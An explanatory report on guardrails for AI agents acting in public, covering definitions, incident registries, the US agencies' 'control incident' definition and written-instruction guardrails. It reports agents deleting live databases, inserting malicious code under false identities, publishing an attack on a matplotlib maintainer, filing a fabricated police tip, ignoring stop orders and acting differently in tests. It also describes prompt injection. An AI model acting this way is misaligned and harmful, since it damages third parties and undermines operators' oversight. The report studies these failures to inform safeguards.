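# Guardrails for AI agents that act in public places

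## What it means for an AI agent to act in public

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions itself, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. Since 2025 several large technology companies have sold agents that work on the open internet, where they send messages, fill in forms and place orders. The people who receive these often never chose to deal with an agent. A guardrail is any measure meant to keep an agent's actions within limits that people have set, from one line of written instructions to a law on who pays for damage.

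### One task, step by step

Suppose a woman has booked a study room at her public library for Thursday and now wants Friday. She gives an agent access to her browser and email and asks it to change the booking. She is the operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent running and gives it its task, accounts and access. The library is the host, because it runs the booking site where the agent acts. The librarian who answers enquiries and another reader who had hoped for the room on Friday are third parties, people whom the agent affects but who neither run it nor asked for its work.

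The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model inside the agent can only request actions such as opening a web page or sending an email. As FAU's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains, the harness, the ordinary software around the model, executes each request and returns the result as another message. In the woman's case, the harness first passes the model her task and a list of tools. The model requests the library's booking page, and the harness fetches it. The page has no button for moving a booking, but it gives an address for enquiries. The model writes a short email and, at its request, the harness sends it from the woman's account. When the librarian replies, the harness passes the reply to the model, which chooses the next action. The loop ends when the model makes no further request.

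Definitions of "agent" differ. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more it acts directly instead of advising. A chatbot that tells the woman whom to write to ranks low on direct action. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a firmer threshold for their survey of 30 products, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They included only products that can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own from a general description of the task.

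Conventional booking software follows steps a programmer wrote in advance, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes, based on what it finds. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig, quoted in Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*, argues that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in blanks that people left. The woman did not say whether the agent may give up Thursday before Friday is certain, or whether it may write again if nobody answers, so the model settles both questions by how it acts.

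An agent can get the details of a task wrong. At a workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues had an agent try to reserve a particular book at one of Washington's public libraries, and it got both the title and the branch wrong. Before the workshop, the agent had succeeded once, and on another try had found the correct book but not the correct branch. Longer tasks are more likely to go wrong because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a twenty-step task without error about 36% of the time.

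Other people can also interfere with the loop, because web pages and emails reach the model as text, just as the woman's task does. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A stranger might leave such text in a comment on the library's events page, and the agent might then use the woman's accounts to act for the stranger, even though neither she nor the librarian had done anything wrong.

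### What sets a public place apart

A public place is a physical or online setting open to strangers. It is semi-public if entry requires an account or an invitation, as with a booking page that asks for a library card number. When an agent sorts files in its operator's own folders, the same person gives the instructions, can check the record of what happened, and suffers the loss if files disappear. When an agent acts in public, these roles fall to different people.

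The librarian gave the agent no instructions and cannot see the ones it has. She sees only one email, so she cannot tell whether the same agent has written to every other branch or will write again in an hour. Sometimes nobody on the operator's side is watching either. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and run without human involvement.

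She may also not know that software wrote to her. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of the 30 products in their index. They read public documents and did not test the agents, so some products may disclose more than their makers document. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three commercial browser agents on online surveys meant for people. Agents sometimes refused on ethical grounds, but Perplexity's agent completed the baseline survey in all ten runs with a minimal prompt. When asked who was answering, Anthropic's Claude agent identified itself correctly 33 times, named ChatGPT once and once denied that a language model was involved, but a truthful answer to that question helps a host only if she asks it.

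Many of the people an agent contacts do not use AI themselves. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 51% of US adults did not use AI chatbots in February 2026.

Toner and colleagues point out that an "undo" button makes mistakes easy to fix, and that many of an agent's actions have no such button. The woman can ask her agent to cancel the Friday booking, but she cannot give the librarian her morning back or recall an email that the librarian has read. The reader who found the room taken and made other plans has no way to reverse what happened.

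### Where a guardrail can sit

Each stage of the loop offers a place for a limit, and so do the library and the legal system around it.

- Written instructions sit in the text that the model reads before it chooses an action, for example "write to the library once, and do not cancel anything".
- Permissions are technical rights to use a tool, account, file or network address, and software outside the model enforces them, so that an agent with the right to draft emails but no right to send them cannot send one.
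- An approval checkpoint holds an action back until a person, or an automatic reviewer, allows it, as when the draft waits on the woman's screen for her to press "send".
- Action limits put a fixed cap on how many actions the agent takes, how fast, at what cost or with what irreversible effect, such as two emails a day.
- Stop mechanisms let someone halt the loop from outside, and safe stopping means that the agent itself ends its work, or asks a person, when it cannot do the task within its scope.
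- Hosts can set rules for automated visitors and check who they are, so the library could require agents to identify themselves or keep them off the booking page.
- Law decides who answers for harm and what developers, operators and hosts must do beforehand.

Instructions influence what the model requests, while permissions, checkpoints and action limits control what the harness carries out, whatever the model requests. This difference matters because Toner and colleagues judged in 2024 that measures inside the model had so far made unwanted behaviour rarer but had not ruled out particular actions. Enforcement outside the model is firmer but less precise. For example, permission to send email covers both polite and rude enquiries, and telling them apart requires a judgement about the message.

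No single party can install all the guardrails. A company that sells a tool for building agents cannot foresee every place where its customers will use them, and the customers cannot inspect the model, as Staufer and colleagues found when they looked at HubSpot's Breeze agents. Each side may therefore rely on a guardrail it assumes the other has put in place. The librarian controls none of the guardrails on the woman's side. Apart from the operator's good sense, only the library's rules and the law protect the librarian.

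### Able, authorised, accepted

Whether an agent can do something, whether its operator has authorised it and whether the people affected have accepted it are separate questions. They are easy to confuse because in unproblematic cases the answers are the same.

An agent's ability depends on the model's skill and on the agent's permissions. Skill varies widely with the task. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) cites an 89.1% success rate on 586 real-website tasks, reported by the makers of Browser Use, an open-source agent framework. On *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of harder tasks that each run across several sites, Perplexity's Comet browser had the highest partial-completion score, 48.0%, but fully completed only 6.0% of the tasks. One of the systems compared ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, so these scores are not an upper limit. The gap between partial and full completion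 still matters to third parties, because a half-finished task leaves changes in place. For example, the agent may have cancelled a Thursday booking without securing one for Friday.

Permissions tend to be broader than the tasks they are granted for. National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* notes that an agent may need access to personal information, accounts or payment details to act for someone. The woman's email login would let the agent read years of correspondence and write to everyone in her address book, but she authorised much less than that. The task scope is the set of actions that the operator has authorised for the task, even if the agent is able to do more. An out-of-scope action is any action outside that set, whether or not it succeeds or does harm. If the agent searches her medical correspondence for a sympathetic reason to give the librarian, that search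 is out of scope even if it finds nothing. In a far more serious case, according to Live Science, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 while it was researching health spending.

Acceptance is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can look it up in the operator's settings. The library publishes an address for enquiries and so accepts email from its readers, but it is unclear whether that covers software writing on a reader's behalf. Perplexity, quoted by Staufer and colleagues, argues that an assistant that fetches a page for a user works "just like a human assistant" and so need not follow the rules that websites set for automated crawlers. The argument is reasonable for one request at a human pace. It weakens as agents multiply, since a library that can answer forty readers a day has not agreed to answer forty agents an hour. Staufer and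 colleagues add that the host may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms.

Opinion polls help only a little in judging what people accept from AI agents in public. YouGov found that 55% of Americans definitely would not let AI decide whether they are hired without human review. Respondents were most willing to let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase, but only 28% would hand over that task entirely. Because these questions concern large stakes and decisions that the respondent could refuse, the answers are little evidence of whether a librarian minds an automated email. In practice, hosts and courts have to infer acceptance from published rules, custom and complaints.

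An agent can also act within its scope in ways that the people affected have not accepted. If the woman tells her agent to write to the library every hour until it gives in, the agent has both the permission and the authorisation to do so. Instructions, permissions and her own approval all reflect her wishes, so they would not protect the librarian unless the developer had built in limits that she could not lift.

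### How agents reached browsers, inboxes and accounts

Research on machines that pursue goals is old. Toner and colleagues begin with a metal mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950, which found its way through a maze by trial and error. Today's kind of agent dates from 2023, when open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI added software that let a language model browse the web and run code. These agents usually got stuck. In May 2024, Microsoft promised tools that would act with less human intervention, and Google previewed an agent that could return a pair of shoes by finding the receipt in the user's email, filling in the return form and scheduling a pickup.

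Products for ordinary users followed in 2025. Perplexity announced Comet in July and OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser, with an optional agent mode, in October, according to *Building Browser Agents*. Anthropic gave its Claude models tools to operate a desktop and later released Claude for Chrome, an extension that works inside the browser sessions a person already has open. A website may therefore receive the agent's actions under the user's own login. Staufer and colleagues' index, which closed at the end of 2025, lists 30 products, 24 of which had appeared or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. By autumn 2026 agent functions were common in browsers, though mostly in limited form. The analytics agency Smart Ranking found them in 10 of the 14 browsers it examined, often as a separate mode, an experiment or a paid extra, according to CNews' *74% опрошенных россиян уже использовали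 встроенные ИИ-функции браузера* (2026).

Many people who could use AI agents do not. In March 2026 Ipsos (2026), working with the research group Epoch AI, surveyed 2,021 US adults. Of the 1,032 who had used an AI service in the past week, 9% had ever used one that completed tasks autonomously. That is about one adult in twenty, if nobody outside that group had done so. The figure may already be too low, because AI use of any kind has grown since. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports, from the same polling series, that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% to 19% between March and August. But people who use AI more often do not necessarily let it take more consequential actions. PYMNTS's *Consumers Stop Sampling AI and Start Relying on It*, based on a survey of 2,439 US consumers around the turn of the year, found that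 the heaviest users had added simpler tasks such as shopping lists and travel plans, while one-click purchases contributed nothing to the growth.

Most agent activity that researchers can measure is programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's own products. According to TechRadar's summary, about half of the tool calls through Anthropic's public interface came from software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent. These figures come from a single supplier that is popular with programmers, but *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a similar pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies, where programming accounted for 58% of the tokens, the small units of text that models process.

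Programming often happens in public. Many open-source projects are hosted on GitHub, a site where strangers can propose changes to one another's code, and the volunteers who maintain a project must read those proposals. By Anthropic's count, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and 2026.

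## What counts as an incident, and what the records show

In everyday speech, an incident is an event in which something went wrong, and a near miss is one in which something almost did. People who keep records of AI failures need more precise definitions, and they use different ones. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two public registries, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and describes them as listing publicly reported cases in which a deployed AI system caused harm or drew public controversy. Computer security teams use "incident" for an attack on a system or its data. In October 2026, three US agencies added the term "control incident" for a case in which an agent itself breaks the limits its operator set.

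Which events count as incidents depends on the definition. No registry would list the library agent's fruitless search of its operator's medical correspondence, because it harmed nobody and no journalist heard of it. It might count under the agencies' definition, which requires a breach but not harm.

### The agencies' definition of a control incident

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the definition on 16 October in a document that sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The agencies use "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

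National Law Review reports the definition of a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers measures that set the task's scope or ensure human oversight, whether explicit or implicit, so an agent can breach a limit that its operator never wrote down. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action.

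A control incident is one that an AI system causes, whereas in a cybersecurity incident the system may be the target. The two overlap when an agent breaks into somebody else's system, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that contacts outsiders or makes a payment without authorisation, or moves physical machinery in ways nobody approved.

The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example would be an agent that found a password outside its task scope but lost its network connection before it could log in. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and one of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It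 used false identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, and the maintainer refused, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. This looks like a completed control incident by the agencies' definition, because the agent had already left the exercise and deceived a stranger, though most people would call it a near miss because the code was never accepted.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An agent that runs errands for a library user is a marginal case for their guidance. Their definition can still be applied to such an agent, but whether an action counts as an incident depends on why the agent took it.

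### An error, a trick and a careless request

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a gym's waiting list while testing what it could do in the booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place. Nobody had told the agent to touch other people's bookings, but the agencies' definition does not depend on the agent's intent. The only doubt is whether losing one place in a queue is "significant". A clearer case is the coding agent that had a routine task in a test environment and deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in roughly nine seconds.

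However, many errors don't breach any limit on the agent's task or on oversight. For example, an agent might reserve the right book at the wrong branch. A count of control incidents would therefore leave out many ordinary mistakes, even when they waste staff time.

The definition excludes actions that an agent is tricked into taking. The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed them. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, for example, a request phrased as routine administration led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. A practical argument for the exclusion is that investigators who find planted text can look for an attacker, but otherwise have to examine the model and its controls. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company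 Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot for organisations that agents harm. The harm to the 45,000 customers is also the same whether or not an outsider prompted the export.

The agencies' work also covers tricked agents, but they belong on a separate list. In slides, NIST proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from their misuse or malfunction. It is considering separate parts for them in its general guidance on incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A tricked agent fits the first category when the attacker reaches it and can resemble the second when it harms somebody else. Measuring how often agents harm third parties would therefore require combining the lists without counting such cases twice.

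Some cases involve both a trick and an error. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an agent that controlled the funds of a cryptocurrency project. A stranger asked it for 4 SOL, a modest sum in another cryptocurrency, and it sent him 5.2% of the project's token supply, worth about $270,000. The stranger may count as an adversarial source, but he asked only for a small transfer, and nobody told the agent to send the rest.

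The case of the careless operator matters most to people like the librarian. Hourly emails to the library are not a control incident if the operator asked for them, however many arrive. The AIAAIC Repository includes a commercial example from Amazon. In a shopping trial, Amazon created listings for independent retailers by copying from their public websites without their knowledge, and some listings showed prices and stock that did not match the retailers' own. Amazon wanted the listings, so the decision to publish them would not count as a control incident, even though the retailers had not agreed to it.

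The agencies treat careless setup of an agent differently from careless instructions to it, since their examples include an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, and a service of Amazon's cloud business in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Someone had been careless with the access, but Wang and colleagues do not report that anyone told Kiro to delete anything.

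The incidents in which Anthropic's models acted against real companies during tests are harder to classify. The Mitiga co-founder writes that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. Nobody had directed the models at a real company, but they had been given false information about their surroundings.

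### 695 incidents from two registries

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how failures between people and agents change as agents act more on their own. They copied both registries on 17 June 2026, which gave them 3,754 records. Few records make clear whether an agent was involved, so they searched for records that named any of 98 agent products, carried the registries' own "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They read the sources behind each one and excluded 255. Of these, 135 did not concern a deployed agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the failure did not arise between the agent and the people who used or encountered it. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

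The search missed some incidents. The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that it had passed over and found 23 that met their criteria. If the sample is typical, the registries contain about 230 more incidents, so the 695 are perhaps three-quarters of what the method was meant to find. All 23 fitted the existing categories.

Two of the researchers built those categories by describing what had failed in 200 of the incidents, grouping similar descriptions and revising the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They ended with 12 failure modes. The first five in the table arise while the agent is working, the next four once something has gone wrong, and the last three over prolonged use. One incident can involve several modes, so the columns add up to more than the number of incidents.

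| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it acts | 88 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 |
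| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent reaches further or does more than the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
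| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person does not restore control | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo the action or obtain redress | 42 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Over repeated use, the agent moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 56 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permissions or decisions delegated for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 28 |
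| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed themselves | 54 | 5 |

The researchers also sorted the incidents into two bands of autonomy, with 453 in the low band and 242 in the high band. In the low band, a person takes part in each contribution the system makes. In the high band, the agent takes the lead, and the person only delegates the task, approves proposals or observes results. Many of the low-band incidents involve chatbots and voice assistants, such as an Alexa speaker that played music at full volume at 2 am while its owner was away. The high band is the better guide to AI agents, although it is also mixed and includes a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla running on Autopilot.

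Boundary violations are the most common mode and the closest to an out-of-scope action as defined here. The match is loose because the category also covers cases where users could not tell what a system had access to, as when Snapchat's chatbot denied having access to a user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Violations by highly autonomous systems are more often actions that affect the world. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs near him, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In another case, the maintainers of an open-source project rejected an agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about one of them and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

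Boundary violations appear in 38% of the incidents in each band, but Wang and colleagues rule out using such comparisons to infer what difference autonomy makes. Their counts describe what people reported and registries recorded, and nobody knows how much the systems in either band were used. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, so any difference between the bands partly reflects differences between older and newer systems.

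Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents and agreed closely. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.95 for autonomy, 0.89 for boundary violations and between 0.74 and 0.93 across all the modes. They then divided the other 556 incidents between them. Both had helped write the definitions, and their agreement doesn't show that the reports were accurate. The registries also leave out important details, including how much autonomy the agent had, whether there was an approval checkpoint and whether anyone could reverse the result.

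### 698 incidents from posts on X

Registries depend heavily on journalists, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London drew on users instead. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI's developers or users intend. They also included "scheming-related" behaviour, which need only be covert or contrary to those intentions. Their count therefore includes agents that openly ignore an order to stop, and many of the incidents they describe are of this sort.

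The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts published on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI along with some problem or strong reaction, and that contained an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each of these from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of the evidence, with instructions to prefer the lower score when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher, the threshold for an incident, and they described 698 separate incidents.

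Most of the incidents only just passed, with 516 scoring 5, which on the researchers' scale means that the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the credibility in some doubt. None scored 9. The only one to score 8 was the case of the agent that published the post about the open-source maintainer, which Wang and colleagues also include. The Kiro outage is in both studies too, so adding their totals would count some incidents twice.

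To check the language model's judgements, the researchers had two experts score 52 posts and compared the model's scores with their consensus. The model agreed with the consensus slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more). This is reassuring about the model's use of the scale, but less so about the total number of incidents. Real incidents are very rare among the posts, and the 52 were chosen to include plenty of examples. If the model wrongly accepted just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, that would add more than 350 false reports, and a test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low.

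Of the findings, the rise in incidents over time relies most on this method. The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold.

Given this comparison, the rise in incidents is unlikely to be just the result of people posting more about AI misbehaving or complaining more about AI in general. If it were, incidents should have grown at roughly the same pace as the posts. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the daily average rose from 2 to 10, and the difference was highly significant in two statistical tests.

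It does not follow that agents became worse behaved. The number of incidents that reach X is the product of three things:

incidents reported = agent runs × chance of an incident per run × chance that someone posts good evidence of it

Adjusting roughly for the 1.7-fold rise in posts leaves a nearly threefold increase to explain. If people ran agents three times as often in the last month as in the first, the chance of an incident per run could have stayed the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues raise this possibility. Several widely used agent products appeared during those months, including the open-source framework OpenClaw in November and Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

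The posts are also an imperfect guide to reporting habits. Incidents made up about 0.2% of the screened posts in the first month and 0.6% in the last. A few hundred users learning to attach a clear screenshot could produce the whole rise while barely changing the number of posts. The study is therefore good evidence that more people were encountering and documenting such behaviour, but much weaker evidence that a given agent had become more likely to misbehave on a given task.

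### What the laboratories have disclosed

AI companies can see what their agents do in tests, but journalists and users cannot. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to the Mitiga co-founder's article. He writes that in about half of them, the agent's actions reached an outside party. Those affected included the AI platform Hugging Face, an Australian government health portal and 15 systems that installed a malicious software package, one of them belonging to a security company. None of these was being used to train or test an agent at the time.

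He thinks the true number is probably over 80, based on his own tally of laboratory reports and other documented cases. His company works in security, and he does not explain how he counted, so the figure is best taken as a sign that 30 is low. The total also depends heavily on whether disclosures, test runs or individual actions are counted. The UK institute's report on its July tests is one disclosure that covers 10 runs and 19 separate actions.

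These disclosures can also come late. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not detect it for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Counts for recent months are therefore likely to grow.

### Who reports, and out of how many runs

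Each of these records includes some kinds of incident and misses others. News coverage favours what is novel, emotive or deadly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database, perhaps because journalists rarely report cases like an agent editing a configuration file against orders. Even two registries with similar aims record different incidents. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both.

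Posts on X come disproportionately from people who work with technology, and employees bound by confidentiality may be unable to post. Companies choose what to publish about their own tests, so a company that looks harder for problems and publishes more will seem to have worse agents than one that publishes little. Third parties are probably the least able to report incidents. For example, a librarian who receives forty strange emails may never learn that an agent wrote them.

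More complete reporting would still leave out the runs in which nothing happened, and without knowing how many there were, nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate. The 319 incidents in the last month of the X study would mean about one in 3,000 runs if people had run agents a million times that month, and about one in three million if they had run them a billion times. The first rate would be alarming for a tool that sends email on its own, and the second might not be. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine the total number of runs. AI companies are better placed to do so, since they could count the uneventful runs in their internal monitoring data.

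Tests can give a rate because the total number of runs is known. The UK institute found unauthorised activity in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. But it had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see the most they could do, so the figure is weak evidence of how a product would behave with those safeguards on. Tests can also understate the rate, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require a random sample of ordinary runs, with a record of what each agent was authorised to do and which guardrails were in place.

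## Written instructions as a guardrail

An instruction guardrail is a written rule that people give the model and trust it to follow. It may be a line in the operator's request, such as "do not cancel anything", or part of the standing instructions that a company gives to every copy of its agent. Nothing in the loop compares the model's requests with the rule. If the model requests a cancellation anyway and no other guardrail is in place, the harness cancels the booking. Instructions are attractive because anyone can write one in a single sentence.

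A written rule can fail because it has a gap that lets the agent do harm without breaking it, because it conflicts with another instruction, or because the agent ignores it. Better wording can close a gap, and an order of priority can settle a conflict, but neither helps much when the agent ignores a clear rule.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model filled in the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website through which the Philadelphia police take tips about unsolved killings. It wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although it had seen nobody.

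Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) has a category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should not have. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model's instructions from that report. They barred it from buying anything, giving out personal data, logging in or opening an account. They also told it not to "submit anything destructive", but did not rule out forms in general.

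The model seems to have followed most of this list. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that it left the form's name and contact fields blank, as the ban on personal data would require. Only the word "destructive" might have covered the tip. The word more readily suggests deleting or breaking something, though a detective might well call a false lead in a murder inquiry destructive. Whether the rule covered the tip therefore depended on how the model read that word.

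A rule against deceiving people might not have helped either. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the model did not treat the form as a message to a person, and it lacked a simpler rule stating that forms on live websites reach real people.

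The website's spam filter caught the tip, and the police say it never reached investigators. After discovering the tip in September, Anthropic ended the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), a restriction that does not depend on how a model interprets written instructions.

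### Forbidden lists and allowed lists

Anthropic's instructions were a list of forbidden acts, so they permitted anything not on the list. An allowed list would instead forbid everything except the acts on it, which for the police page might be reading and using the search box. The table applies both lists to ten illustrative acts, some of which the real page may not offer.

| Act on the police page | Would a user reasonably want it? | Forbidden list | Allowed list |
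|---|---|---|---|
| Read a case description | Yes | Permits | Permits |
| Open the next case | Yes | Permits | Permits |
| Search the cases by street | Yes | Permits | Permits, as an exception |
| Send a true, anonymous tip that the user dictated | Yes | Permits | Forbids |
| Point out a misspelt name through the form | Yes | Permits | Forbids |
| Sign the user up for news of a case by email | Yes | Forbids | Forbids |
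| Send an invented tip | No | Permits | Forbids |
| Send the same tip twenty times | No | Permits | Forbids |
| Create an account in a made-up name | No | Forbids | Forbids |
| Name a neighbour as a witness, with his phone number | No | Forbids | Forbids |

The forbidden list rules out two of the four unwanted acts and one of the six useful ones. The allowed list rules out all four unwanted acts, but also three of the useful ones, including an honest tip that might help solve a murder.

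The totals would differ for other acts, but the two lists would still err in opposite directions. A list of forbidden acts permits anything its author didn't think of, while a list of allowed acts forbids it. Adding "submit no forms" to Anthropic's list would have prevented the Philadelphia tip if the model had obeyed, but it would not cover a live chat or a voting button on the next page. When a test picks pages at random, nobody can know in advance what they will contain.

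The two kinds of mistake also affect different people. If an allowed list is too strict, the operator notices that the task is undone and can add an exception. If a forbidden list is too loose, the police or the librarian are harmed instead. That is a good reason to prefer allowed lists in public places, especially for agents that nobody is watching. But an agent that exists to send messages needs an exception for sending them, and the operator then has to specify which messages are allowed. This brings back the original problem on a smaller scale.

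### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. In February 2026 an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, running on the OpenClaw framework, proposed a small speed improvement to the library's code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions and because the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. On 11 February the agent published a post accusing him of gatekeeping, then linked to it under the closed proposal with the advice "Judge the code, not the coder". Both studies described earlier include this incident.

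The agent soon also published an apology. It was still proposing code to other projects and blogging as it went when Willison (2026) wrote about the case on 12 February in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The apology did not undo the effect on Shambaugh's reputation. In a follow-up post of the same title, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, he estimated that a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its blog rather than to his account.

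An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a text file called its soul document. The default version includes the lines "be genuinely helpful", "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking". Shambaugh guesses that these lines could have led to the attack if the operator had added that the agent was a specialist in scientific code who would improve open-source projects and write about the experience. The agent might then have treated the rejection as an attack on its identity and purpose, and an indignant article would have fit the instructions to be resourceful and have opinions.

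If he is right, no single line was at fault. Each is harmless in an agent that tidies its operator's files, but none of the lines he quotes gives priority to a maintainer's refusal. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* makes a general version of this point. The standing instructions for some models are as long as a book chapter, and according to the article, probably no one can find every conflict in a text that long or write a useful one without any. OpenClaw's agent can also edit its own soul document while it runs, so it could change or remove the rules in it.

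All this assumes that the agent acted without direction, which is uncertain. Shambaugh thinks it self-evident that software wrote and uploaded the post, but he considers it entirely possible that a person asked for it or wrote retaliation into the soul document. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that an operator could also easily have ordered it. Nobody had said the agent was theirs when Shambaugh wrote his follow-up. An operator's account would not settle the question, since an operator has an obvious reason to blame the software. Stronger evidence would be the harness's record of every message the operator sent and the earlier versions of the soul document.

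Whether a person ordered the post determines what kind of failure this was. If someone did, the agent followed its instructions, and the case is not a control incident by the US agencies' definition. Shambaugh argues that the distinction hardly matters to the target, because one person with a hundred such agents could do the same to thousands of people and remain untraceable. He is right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the distinction, since rewording a soul document does nothing about an operator who wants the attack.

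### Rules that agents had and did not follow

In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the running system. Replit's chief executive apologised, according to a Tom's Hardware report. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the report among cases of agents crossing explicit limits. The agent called the deletion a "catastrophic error in judgment", but this is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates such explanations afterwards in the same way as any other text. The freeze had been declared, but the agent still had permission to delete the database and could not have deleted it otherwise.

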